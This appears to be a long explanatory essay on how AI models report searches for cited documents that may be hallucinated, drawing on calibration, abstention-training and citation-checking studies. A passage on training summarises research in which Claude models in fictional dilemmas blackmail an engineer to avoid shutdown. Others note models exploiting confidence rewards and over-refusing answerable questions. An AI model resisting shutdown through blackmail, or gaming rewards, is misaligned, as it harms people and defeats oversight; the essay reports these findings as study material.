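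People write to libraries and archives asking for documents that AI invented. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* describes requests for nonexistent books attributed to real authors, after two American newspapers published a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI.

In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a heavily used historical archive, published a warning about chatbots. Its *Important notice* reports that chatbots have invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. The notice's claim that chatbots always produce an answer is too strong, since many now decline some questions. The most useful part is its list of reasons why someone may fail to find a reference. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made it up,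 and none of these means that the ICRC is hiding anything.

Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT wrote 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these emails contain false citations. The library's Sarah Falls says it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published article should appear in an index and in many libraries, but a letter may survive in only one box, which the catalogue may describe without listing its contents. For such a letter, c is low even when the catalogue search works perfectly.

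### Dead links and invented links

A web address can fail because the page has been removed or because it never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish the two cases. It classifies a dead address as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

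The researchers tested ten models and research agents, most of which now have successors. Between 5 and 18 percent of the links didn't work, and 3 to 13 percent of all links also had no archived copy. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had once led to real pages, but none of those from four of the company's other models had.

Rao and colleagues call their figures for hallucinated links lower bounds, but they may not be, because the Wayback Machine has never saved some real pages, and each of those counts as hallucinated once it goes offline. An assistant should treat a missing archive copy as a reason to suspect that a link is hallucinated, not as proof.

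Many links that seem to fail aren't dead. The team opened 600 links with unclear errors in an automated browser, and 89 percent led to a working page or to a site that was blocking access. Among links that had returned an "access forbidden" error, the figure was 99.7 percent.

| What happens | What the assistant can write |
|---|---|
| The page is missing, but an archived copy exists | "The original page has gone. This archived copy from 2019 has the text." |
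| The page is missing and there is no archived copy | "This address doesn't work, and I found no archived copy. The address may be wrong or invented." |
| The site refuses access or the request times out | "I couldn't open this page. It may work in your browser." |

A chatbot can attach an invented address to a real article, so the assistant should still search for the title when the address is false.

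### What a negative report should state

The person needs to know how likely the search was to find the document if it exists, because that determines how much a failed search should change their mind. "I searched extensively" doesn't help with that. The assistant should name the places it searched and the titles and spellings it tried, because the person may know a better spelling or notice an obvious gap. It should also list anything it couldn't open, since the document could be there.

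The most informative place to check is where the document should be. A librarian named Marcyk told Roth (2026), a reporter for a Michigan public broadcaster, that she can't prove an article doesn't exist. Instead she explains, "If this were a real article, here's where I'd expect to find it", and adds that it isn't there. If an article is missing from the contents list of the right journal issue, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist than any number of failed web searches.

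Finally, the assistant should suggest a place to look next that could succeed where the earlier searches failed, such as the author's own list of publications if the title may be wrong.

*Testing Our Foundations* includes a good test case. A 2025 conference paper cites "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", by Andrzej Boguslawski and others, in the proceedings of the 2025 SIGCSE Technical Symposium. The researchers found no record of that title anywhere. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the paper, and it makes the searches mentioned below. It could report:

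> "I didn't find this paper. The reference places it in the 2025 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, but it isn't in the contents list of either volume, so at least that detail is wrong. I also searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the full title, its main words, and the author as both Boguslawski and Bogusławski. DBLP didn't respond, so I haven't checked it. The paper may have appeared elsewhere under another title, or the reference may be invented. The author's publication list is the best place to look next. Where did you find the reference?"

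Reporting "This paper does not exist" would stop the person from looking for a real paper whose title was garbled, even though the statement is brief and may be true.

For a letter in an archive, the assistant should claim less:

> "The ICRC's online catalogue has no entry under the number you gave. The catalogue may not list individual letters, so this is weak evidence. An archivist can tell you whether the number fits the archive's system."

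If the number came from a chatbot, the assistant should suggest mentioning that in the email to the archivist. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers for this information and to limit the time its staff spend checking such requests.

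## How to train the behaviour

Developers usually train and compare models on tests that reward a confident guess. A right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If a candidate has a probability p of being the requested document, naming it scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so a model gains by guessing even when the chance of being right is only 5 percent.

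Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer with invented details. Search tools don't remove the problem, because when a search fails, a guess might still score and an abstention still scores nothing.

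### Penalties that set a threshold

The simplest repair is to subtract k points for a wrong identification. Naming a source then earns, on average,

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 3, the assistant should name a source only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. The Turing candidate from the scoring example, at 76 percent, would barely qualify, with an average of 0.04 points. Kalai and colleagues write the same rule in reverse, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a threshold of t. (They print a penalty of 2 for a 75 percent threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

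They also recommend stating the threshold in the instructions, because no single model can be best at every threshold if it has to guess which one applies. This suits document requests because the right threshold depends on the person. The reader on the train needed 50 percent and the editor 99 percent, which correspond to penalties of 1 and 99. A developer could include the person's purpose in each training request and vary the penalty to match.

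A scheme with only right, wrong and abstain has no place for a lead. The scores below add one.

| Report | Candidate is right | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names it as the requested document | +1 | −7.8 |
| Presents it as a possibility | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Leaves it out | 0 | 0 |

With these scores, presenting a candidate as a possibility is better than leaving it out if the chance that it is the right document is above 25 percent. Above 95 percent, naming it as the match is better still. These are the thresholds calculated earlier for someone who would lose 100 minutes to a false identification. At 76 percent, presenting the Turing article as a possibility earns 0.41 points on average, while naming it loses 1.11.

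### Scoring a stated probability

A threshold treats 76 and 94 percent confidence alike. To teach finer distinctions, a developer can have the model state a probability and grade it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score when the stated probability is the true one. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. With several possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences. Lower scores are better.

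Suppose someone asks for Turing's "Can Machines Think?" and the index has two possible matches, the 1956 reprint of his paper and a transcript of his 1951 talk. Based on the evidence, there is a 70 percent chance that the person wants the paper, a 20 percent chance that they want the talk and a 10 percent chance that they want something else.

| What the person wanted | Penalty for stating 70, 20 and 10 percent | Penalty for stating 100, 0 and 0 percent | Penalty for stating a third each |
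|---|---|---|---|
| The paper, available as a reprint | 0.14 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The talk | 1.14 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Something else, so no match | 1.34 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The overconfident report scores best 70 percent of the time but not on average. The non-committal report has an even lower average here, so the rule discourages both overclaiming and underclaiming.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of grading. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating the probability, p, that it is right, which earns p² on average.

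Because p² is never negative, this reward teaches a model to offer its best candidate with a low number attached rather than to abstain. The developer still needs a threshold to decide whether the report identifies the candidate as the match ("this is") or presents it as a lead ("the closest thing I found"). The person reading the report doesn't have to see the number.

Some proper scoring rules don't work in this combination. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalty, and Damani and colleagues show that it can reward deliberate errors. With natural logarithms, an honest answer that is 50 percent likely to be right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would earn 0, a better score, by naming a document it knows isn't the one requested and reporting zero confidence.

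### What calibration training achieves

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each of the 20,000 training questions required facts from two paragraphs. The team kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. Irrelevant paragraphs brought the total to eight for every question.

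In the results, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on this task | Calibration error on this task | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

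Training with right-or-wrong rewards narrowed the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the trained task, because the model got many more answers right, but widened the gap on the other tests. The combined reward nearly closed the gap on the trained task with almost no loss of accuracy, and halved it on the other tests. Asking the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the combined reward.

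A calibration error of 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that is right 62.1 percent of the time could state 62.1 percent for every answer and have no calibration error. Its Brier score would be 0.235, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model assigned the higher confidence to the right one about 69 percent of the time. It had mostly learned to be less confident in general. It had learned less about which answers to doubt, which is what someone with a single request needs.

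On the other tests, the model also gave contradictory answers to the same question and assigned them probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. An assistant with this fault could call both of Turing's BBC programmes "probably the one you want". Training on a full list of candidates, with probabilities that must add up to 100 percent, would prevent this.

Models can also learn to exploit a confidence reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards in which the credit for a right answer varies with the stated confidence, and shows models exploiting them on practical datasets. A developer should therefore check which answers the model chooses as well as its calibration error.

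### Training models to refuse

Developers can also train for abstention directly, with examples in which the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) compared three models trained this way with the models they were built from. The test has 700 answerable questions about the game Minecraft and 300 that can't be answered from the searchable copy of its wiki, because they are about features the wiki described only after the copy was made.

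Training increased correct refusals in all three models but reduced correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct acknowledged that it lacked the answer on 35.7 percent of the unanswerable questions, and Trust-Align 3B, a version trained to abstain, did so on 89.3 percent. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions. None of the trained models achieved a clearly better combination of correct answers and correct refusals than the untrained models in the study. A research assistant trained this way would tell people it couldn't find papers that were in its search results.

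Li and Gu (2026) got much better results from a far smaller intervention in *AbstentionOPSD*. They trained the Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call without giving the initial rate. At each of ten steps, each model wrote 32 answers. A frozen copy of the model had an extra instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. Training then moved the original model's word choices towards those of the copy.

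| Qwen3-4B | Right on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

One example can hardly teach a model to detect missing information in history and graduate-level science. Li and Gu argue that the model could already detect it, and that training made it act on what it detected. Before training, when Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise while reasoning, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true of document requests, but if it is, an assistant may detect that the year is wrong and still cite the paper.

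The choice of example matters. Training on the same problem with the initial rate restored produced no improvement. Training on two problems from the middle of Li and Gu's ranking made the model refuse more than 6 percent of answerable questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did better with the instruction than with the training.

Even the successful training isn't worthwhile for every assistant. It gained 11.3 points on unanswerable questions and lost 3.2 on answerable ones, compared with only giving the instruction. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction is better when fewer than about 22 percent of requests are unanswerable. The share could easily be lower than that among people asking for papers they have read.

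### What reasoning training does to abstention

The earlier figure, that reasoning training weakened abstention by 24 percent, comes from two pairs of models. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (*AbstentionBench*, 2025) compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 each with the ordinary model it was built from. When they gave s1.1 more room to reason, it solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on one test less often. The written reasoning often included doubt that was missing from the final answer.

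Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved over the first two stages, when the model was trained on example answers and then on human preferences. It got worse in the last stage, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. But for questions with missing context, the kind most like a request for a missing document, abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage. The team suspects that the training examples included too few such questions. If so, changing the reward alone won't be enough.

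All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. Thakur and colleagues tested newer ones, including 13 that can run with or without a reasoning step. Without retrieval, reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none. With retrieval, the effect varied by model, so the problem may be less serious for an assistant that searches.

More worryingly, reasoning often replaced "I don't know" with a denial that the thing existed. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B answered that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give none. The item appeared in the wiki a few months after the date of the searchable copy. Telling someone that a paper doesn't exist because one index lacks it is the same mistake. A reward that counts both "I don't know" and a denial as abstentions would encourage it.

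Two recent methods change how training rewards reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and proposed rewarding efficiency. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends Damani and colleagues' reward to cover the confidence a model states while reasoning, as well as in its final answer. That could help if the model expresses doubt in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer.

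### Building the training data

None of this work trains a model to report how a near-match relates to a request. In the closest precedents, Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs, and Kirichenko and colleagues removed the context from mathematics and science questions. The design proposed below extends this idea to whole documents, which no published study appears to have tried.

The developer takes a real document with known near matches, such as a reprint, an earlier version and a different work with a similar title. They write a request for the document, sometimes with a wrong year or a paraphrased title, and pair that request with several versions of a search index.

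| What the index contains | Report to reward | Report to penalise |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | Names it plainly | Calls it "possibly related" |
| Only a reprint | Identifies the work and calls the copy a reprint | Gives the reprint's page numbers as the original's |
| Only an earlier version | Names the version and says that a later one may differ | Presents its wording or figures as final |
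| Only a work with a similar title | Names no source, but may offer the work as a lead | Names the work as the requested document |
| Nothing related | Says what it searched and that it found nothing | Says that the document does not exist |

The developer removed a real document, so they know it exists and can mark "no such paper exists" as false in every row. Some training requests should also contain invented references, since people ask for those too. Denying that such a paper exists would be correct, but the assistant would still lack adequate evidence for the denial. Thakur and colleagues mark an unsupported denial as a failure even if it is right, and a reward for document requests should do the same.

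Using the same request in every row stops the model from learning to answer from the request alone. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes models trained to abstain when a question about a robot's surroundings had no answer. The models gave the same answer to a question whatever the scene showed, and simple classifiers that read only the question did just as well. The models had learned that certain words, such as "who", tended to appear in unanswerable questions. If every training request for Turing's "Can a Machine Think?" had no match, an assistant could learn to refuse that title without looking at the search results.

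The developer must also remove every copy of the document from the index, including copies under other titles, or the grader will penalize the assistant for finding one. Searching for the document's opening sentence would catch many of these copies. Recent or obscure documents make better examples than Turing's paper, which any current model can describe from memory. Thakur and colleagues checked whether models could answer from memory by asking their unanswerable questions without retrieval. An assistant that identifies a document from memory may still be right, so the grader should score the identification separately from any claim to have read the text.

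Some training requests should involve several rounds of searching. When Thakur and colleagues let models ask for more passages, correct abstention fell from 56.4 to 46.4 percent on average, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but with more searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the extra text and the extra decisions, but an assistant that keeps searching for a missing document will also collect more near-matches.

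The developer may not need reinforcement learning to train the model to identify the relation. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct label is known, a model can learn directly from the scoring rule and reach the same result with less random variation. Here the developer knows whether the remaining document is a reprint or a different work. Reinforcement learning would still be useful for the search and the written report, where many answers can be good.

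A reward for citations has to check both that the cited passage supports the claim and that it comes from the document the report names. Otherwise, it would reward quoting another company's contract in the Evelozcity case. The grader should also score each reference as a whole, because giving credit for each correct field would reward chimeric references.

The proportion of missing documents in the training data affects how much the assistant hedges. Suppose the document is missing for half of the training requests but only a tenth of real ones. If the assistant has learned the training proportion, it will report a 50 percent chance that the document is present when the search results favour neither possibility, although the right figure for real requests is 90 percent. Its reports would be far too cautious even though it was perfectly calibrated in training. The developer can avoid this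 by matching the training proportion to real requests, or by correcting the probabilities afterwards.

The grader is another weak point. Thakur and colleagues used a language model to sort responses, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 96 percent of a sample of 70. Most of the mismatches were responses in which a model said it lacked information and then said the item did not exist. If training used a grader with this weakness, the assistant could learn to write "I didn't find this paper. It does not exist."

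### Principles or drilled cases

No training set can cover every way one document can resemble another, so the behaviour needs to carry over to new cases. The best evidence on how to achieve this comes from work on a very different problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

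Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of it behaving well in similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new transcripts with an instruction to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the reasons for behaving well, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent. With a larger set of about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), the rate fell to about 1 percent.

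Another set achieved the same result with only 3 million tokens. In its conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The model trained on this set also did better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on near-copies of the test. However, the improvement depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

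In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a description of intended behaviour before giving them examples to imitate. Two models trained on identical examples could still end up with different values, depending on which description the earlier documents discussed.

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's less optimistic account is compatible with the earlier one, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of many datasets, and several of the others had little effect.

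For document requests, the equivalent of the advice conversations might be a conversation in which a user asks, "I have the 1956 reprint. Can I cite its page numbers as *Mind*'s?" The assistant would explain that a reader who opened the journal wouldn't find the passage on those pages, and suggest citing the anthology instead. Though this too is untested, training on such conversations might teach the assistant why it should distinguish a reprint from the original. The same reason applies to translations and drafts that the training data never mentions.

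Principles alone are unlikely to be enough, because identifying a source is partly a skill. An assistant committed to honest reporting could still fail to notice that page 436 of Copeland's book belongs to his introduction. It would probably need practice at comparing records and texts to catch that, and explanations to teach it to report what it found. Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that demonstrations and principles work best together.

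## How to test the behaviour

A single accuracy figure won't show whether an assistant reports near-matches well. An assistant that always names the top search result will score highly if every requested document is in the index, and one that refuses every request will get full marks if every document is missing. A better test puts each request through several matched conditions, so that no fixed habit works in all of them. The design below extends the proposed training design, using documents the assistant didn't see in training.

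### Five conditions for each request

An example request is "Turing's 1951 BBC talk about whether machines can think". The full index contains the script of the talk, the text printed in 1999, and the discussion broadcast in January 1952.

| Condition | What the tester changes | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Document available | Nothing | Names the talk |
| Only a version available | Removes the script | Names the talk and says that this is the printed text |
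| Only a similar work available | Removes the script and the printed text | Names no source, but may offer the 1952 discussion as a lead |
| Several candidates | Restores the index and shortens the request to "Turing's BBC broadcast about whether machines can think" | Lists both broadcasts without choosing |
| Nothing available | Removes all three | Says what it searched and that it found nothing |

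The tester creates several candidate matches by changing the request and leaving the index alone. Deleting the year and the word "talk" from the request makes both broadcasts fit, and any difference in the report must come from those missing details.

Each request produces five reports, which the tester can score separately or as a set. If an assistant is right 90 percent of the time in each condition, and its errors are independent across conditions, it gets all five reports right for only 59 percent of requests. The test also needs a fair number of requests, because a measured rate of 10 percent in one condition has a margin of error of about 8 points with 50 requests and about 4 points with 200.

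The five conditions are equally common in the test but not in real use. Suppose an assistant overclaims in 2 percent of reports when the document is available and 30 percent in each of the other conditions. Its average across the test is 24.4 percent. If the document is available for nine in ten real requests, users will see overclaiming in 4.8 percent of reports. The tester should publish a rate for each condition so that others can weight the rates by how often each condition occurs in their own use.

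### What to measure

Four of the measures are simple proportions:

- overclaiming rate = reports that claim more than the evidence supports ÷ all reports
- underclaiming rate = reports that hedge or decline needlessly ÷ reports where the evidence identifies the document
- relation accuracy = reports that name the correct relation ÷ reports where the search found something to describe
- depth accuracy = reports that state the reading depth truthfully ÷ reports where the search found something to describe

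"The evidence" means what the assistant opened, which the tester can see in the system's log. The tester can also use the log to check how much of each document the assistant read, without having to judge its wording.

To measure calibration, the tester has the assistant record, separately from its report, the probability that its best candidate is the requested document, and then computes the Brier score. People read the report's wording and not this probability, so the tester should also count how often a document introduced with "this is" is the right one.

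Here is how one set of reports might score.

| Condition | Report | Log | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document available | "I found a talk by Turing that may be related to your request." | Full script | 60% | Underclaims; gives no relation or reading depth |
| Only a version available | "This is Turing's 1951 talk, in the text printed in 1999. I read it in full." | First page | 90% | Right document and relation; false reading depth |
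| Only a similar work available | "This is the talk you asked for. I read the full text." | Full text of the 1952 discussion | 90% | Overclaims; wrong relation; true reading depth |
| Several candidates | "Two broadcasts fit, from May 1951 and January 1952. I've seen only the catalogue entries. Did Turing speak alone?" | Catalogue entries | 50% | Correct |
| Nothing available | "I searched the library by author and title and didn't find this talk." | Two searches | – | Correct |

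The overclaiming rate is one in five. The underclaiming rate is one in two, because the evidence identified the talk only in the first two conditions. Relation accuracy and depth accuracy are both two in four. The Brier score averages 0.31 over the four reports with a candidate, which is worse than the 0.25 the assistant would get by stating 50 percent every time. Most of that score comes from the 90 percent confidence it gave to the wrong broadcast.

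An assistant that always wrote "I couldn't identify this document" would be right not to name a source in three of the five conditions. It would therefore score 60 percent on a plain count of right decisions, but its underclaiming rate would be 100 percent.

### Munin's withheld papers

The closest existing experiment is Fischer and colleagues' test of Munin. They chose 50 biology questions that each depend on one paper in the library and asked each question twice, the second time using a copy of the library without the 49 source papers and the 2,247 chunks made from them. They also cut off web access so that the assistant couldn't fetch the missing papers from elsewhere.

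| Outcome | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the paper present, of 50 | 32 | 27 | 20 |
| Of those, declined once the paper was gone | 28 (88%) | 24 (89%) | 16 (80%) |
| Of those, still answered correctly | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Of those, answered wrongly | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The scorer left two of gpt-oss-20b's answers unclassified. Asking each question twice gives much stronger evidence than a set of unanswerable questions would, because it shows that the model could answer when it had the paper. But the samples are small, and the rate for Qwen3.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 97 percent.

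The percentages also cover only questions the model initially answered correctly. Qwen3.8 declined 42 percent of the questions even when the library contained every source paper. A user would see many of those refusals as underclaiming, and the headline figure of about nine in ten doesn't include them.

It is easy to withhold a paper incompletely. Fischer and colleagues added a second index of chunks to Munin, but their procedure for removing papers didn't cover it. The assistant could still reach text that should have been removed, so the test was invalid until they noticed. They now check before every run that each paper is present in one library and absent from the other.

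In a separate test, each model received 100 invented references: 80 nonexistent DOIs and 20 descriptions of papers that don't exist. This time the models had web access. Qwen3.6 refused 98 and Qwen3.8 refused all 100. The scorer counted 72 refusals from gpt-oss-20b, which gave no final answer to another 20. No model cited a paper from the library in place of the invented one in any of the 300 trials. That is a very good result, but a model that made no such substitutions in 100 trials could still have a true substitution rate of nearly 4 percent.

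However, the scoring rule handles near-matches poorly because it counts any DOI from the library as a fabricated citation. An assistant would fail if it wrote "I didn't find this paper, but your library has one on the same subject" and gave that paper's DOI, although this is often the most useful thing it could report.

### CiteAudit and its strict titles

Most other tests start from a reference and require a verdict on it. For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references: 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 have wrong authors, and 500 have a wrong venue, year or identifier. The other 467 come from real manuscripts. At least two members of the team reviewed each reference, and they dropped any they couldn't agree on. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the doubtful cases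 that would test an assistant's judgement most.

Every word of an academic title must match, and a checker may ignore only differences in capitals, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. Authors' names may be given as initials, listed in a different order or shortened with "et al." The year may differ by up to two when a preprint later became a published paper.

Under these rules, a reference labelled "fake" often cites a real paper but contains a mistake. When Tong and colleagues built CiteResolve, they traced 252 of the "fake" references from real manuscripts to one real work each. An assistant that reported those references as fake would mislead the person in all those cases.

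The table shows how some of the checkers did on the altered references and on those from real manuscripts. A false alarm is a real reference that the checker marked as fake.

| Checker | Fakes caught, altered set | False alarms, altered set | Fakes caught, real manuscripts | False alarms, real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
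| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, and report that GPTZero, a commercial detection tool, caught the same share of fakes in both. But the false alarm rates differed widely. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the altered set but wrongly rejected nearly half of the real references from manuscripts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 94 percent on the altered set to 26 percent on the manuscript set. A developer who chose a checker based on the altered set alone could make a serious mistake, and so could one who relied on a near-match test built only from tidy catalogue records.

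### Near-miss titles and preprints in HALLMARK

HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, has 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 are correct references and 1,490 contain one of 14 types of error. Several types are near-matches, such as a slightly altered title ("Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need") or a conference listed as the venue for a paper that exists only as a preprint.

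Models working from memory caught nearly all the crude errors, such as placeholder authors, but did worse on subtle ones. GPT-5.1 caught 58 percent of near-miss titles, 74 percent of preprints cited as published, and 45 percent of references with another paper's author list. The team's rule-based program, bibtex-updater, caught 98.5 percent of the swapped author lists by looking up the records. When the team added the program's findings to GPT-5.1's prompt, the model still caught only 48 percent of the swapped lists, because it often dismissed a mismatch as a database error. A test should therefore compare the assistant's report with the evidence it retrieved, since an assistant can retrieve the right record and still report the wrong thing.

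Letting models search for themselves helped them catch more faulty references, but they also wrongly flagged more real ones. With up to five lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7 percent of the faulty references, up from 83.7, but its false positive rate rose from 41.1 to 47.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99 percent with tools, but its false positive rate more than tripled to 43.1 percent. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Each database lacks many real papers, so searching more databases makes it more likely that at least one will have no record of a real paper.

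Kim and colleagues checked this explanation by applying three fixed rules to the same searches of Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv.

| Rule for flagging a reference | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| None has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging a reference only when all three searches fail avoids most false alarms, but it misses many faulty references because the searches find the real work they describe. The better method combines that rule with a check for details that contradict the record. Bibtex-updater does this, and it caught 82 percent of faulty references while flagging 5.1 percent of correct ones. When it passed the cases it couldn't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two together caught 99 percent and flagged 3.7 percent. These figures probably overstate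 the accuracy, because the same team developed the program and the benchmark together.

Some lookups fail because a service is down or rejects the request. During these experiments, Semantic Scholar rejected every request made with the team's access key. A checker that records a rejected request as "no match" repeats the error behind the corrected survey-paper audit. In one comparison, better access keys and slower requests cut the share of references with an unfinished lookup from 53.7 to 10.0 percent. Testers should either log every failed lookup or give all the assistants the same frozen copy of an index.

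The prompt, the date of the run and the age of the documents can each change a result as much as the choice of model. A shorter prompt lowered GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58 to 21 percent on a sample of 150 references. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2 to 15.4 percent between May and September 2026, although the team kept the model name, prompt and settings the same. GPT-5.1 flagged 76 percent of correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025, often because they were unfamiliar. A fair comparison needs the same instructions, runs close together in time, and plenty of recent documents. The ranking of the models hardly changed with the prompt, so it is more reliable than any single rate.

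### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker with good error rates can still be wrong about most of what it flags, because correct references are so much more common than faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, caught 90.6 percent of HALLMARK's faulty references and flagged 15.4 percent of the correct ones. Suppose an editor runs it on 10,000 references, of which 2 percent are faulty:

- of the 200 faulty references, it flags 181
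- of the 9,800 correct references, it flags 1,509

Only 181 of the 1,690 flags are right, which is 10.7 percent, or about one in nine. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and P the share of references that are faulty,

share of flags that are right = dP / (dP + f(1 − P))

For half the editor's flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8 percent.

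The share of flags that are right depends heavily on where the references come from. If 0.14 percent of the references were faulty, the rate in the corrected survey-paper audit, about one flag in 120 would be right. If 30 percent were faulty, as could easily happen with a list that a chatbot wrote from memory, 72 percent of the flags would be right. An assistant could reasonably use the same checker for both lists, but it should word its warnings differently.

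The flags still help the editor. Only 19 of the 8,310 unflagged references are faulty, or about 0.2 percent, compared with 2 percent of all the references at the start. But the editor has to check the 1,690 flagged references by hand.

### Disagreement about what to count

Four of HALLMARK's error types describe a real work inaccurately: a wrong conference, a preprint cited as published, a shortened author list, and a preprint with both the wrong venue and the wrong year. They make up 27 percent of the faulty references in its main held-out set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers on that set twice, first counting these types as hallucinations and then counting any flag on them as a false accusation. Sixteen of the 20 changed rank, including the one in first place.

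The combination of bibtex-updater and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest under the original labels, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Under the other reading it fell to 0.67, behind bibtex-updater alone at 0.69. The combination had flagged nearly all the real works with wrong details, which is useful for copy-editing but a weakness when the purpose is to catch fabrication.

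In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML gave its area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group of submissions, rules that differ from both benchmarks.

| Fault in a reference to a real paper | CiteAudit | HALLMARK | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word of the title is different | Fake | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| The title lacks a hyphen | Real | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
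| The authors are those of another paper | Fake | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| The conference is real but wrong | Fake | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| The conference doesn't exist | Fake | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

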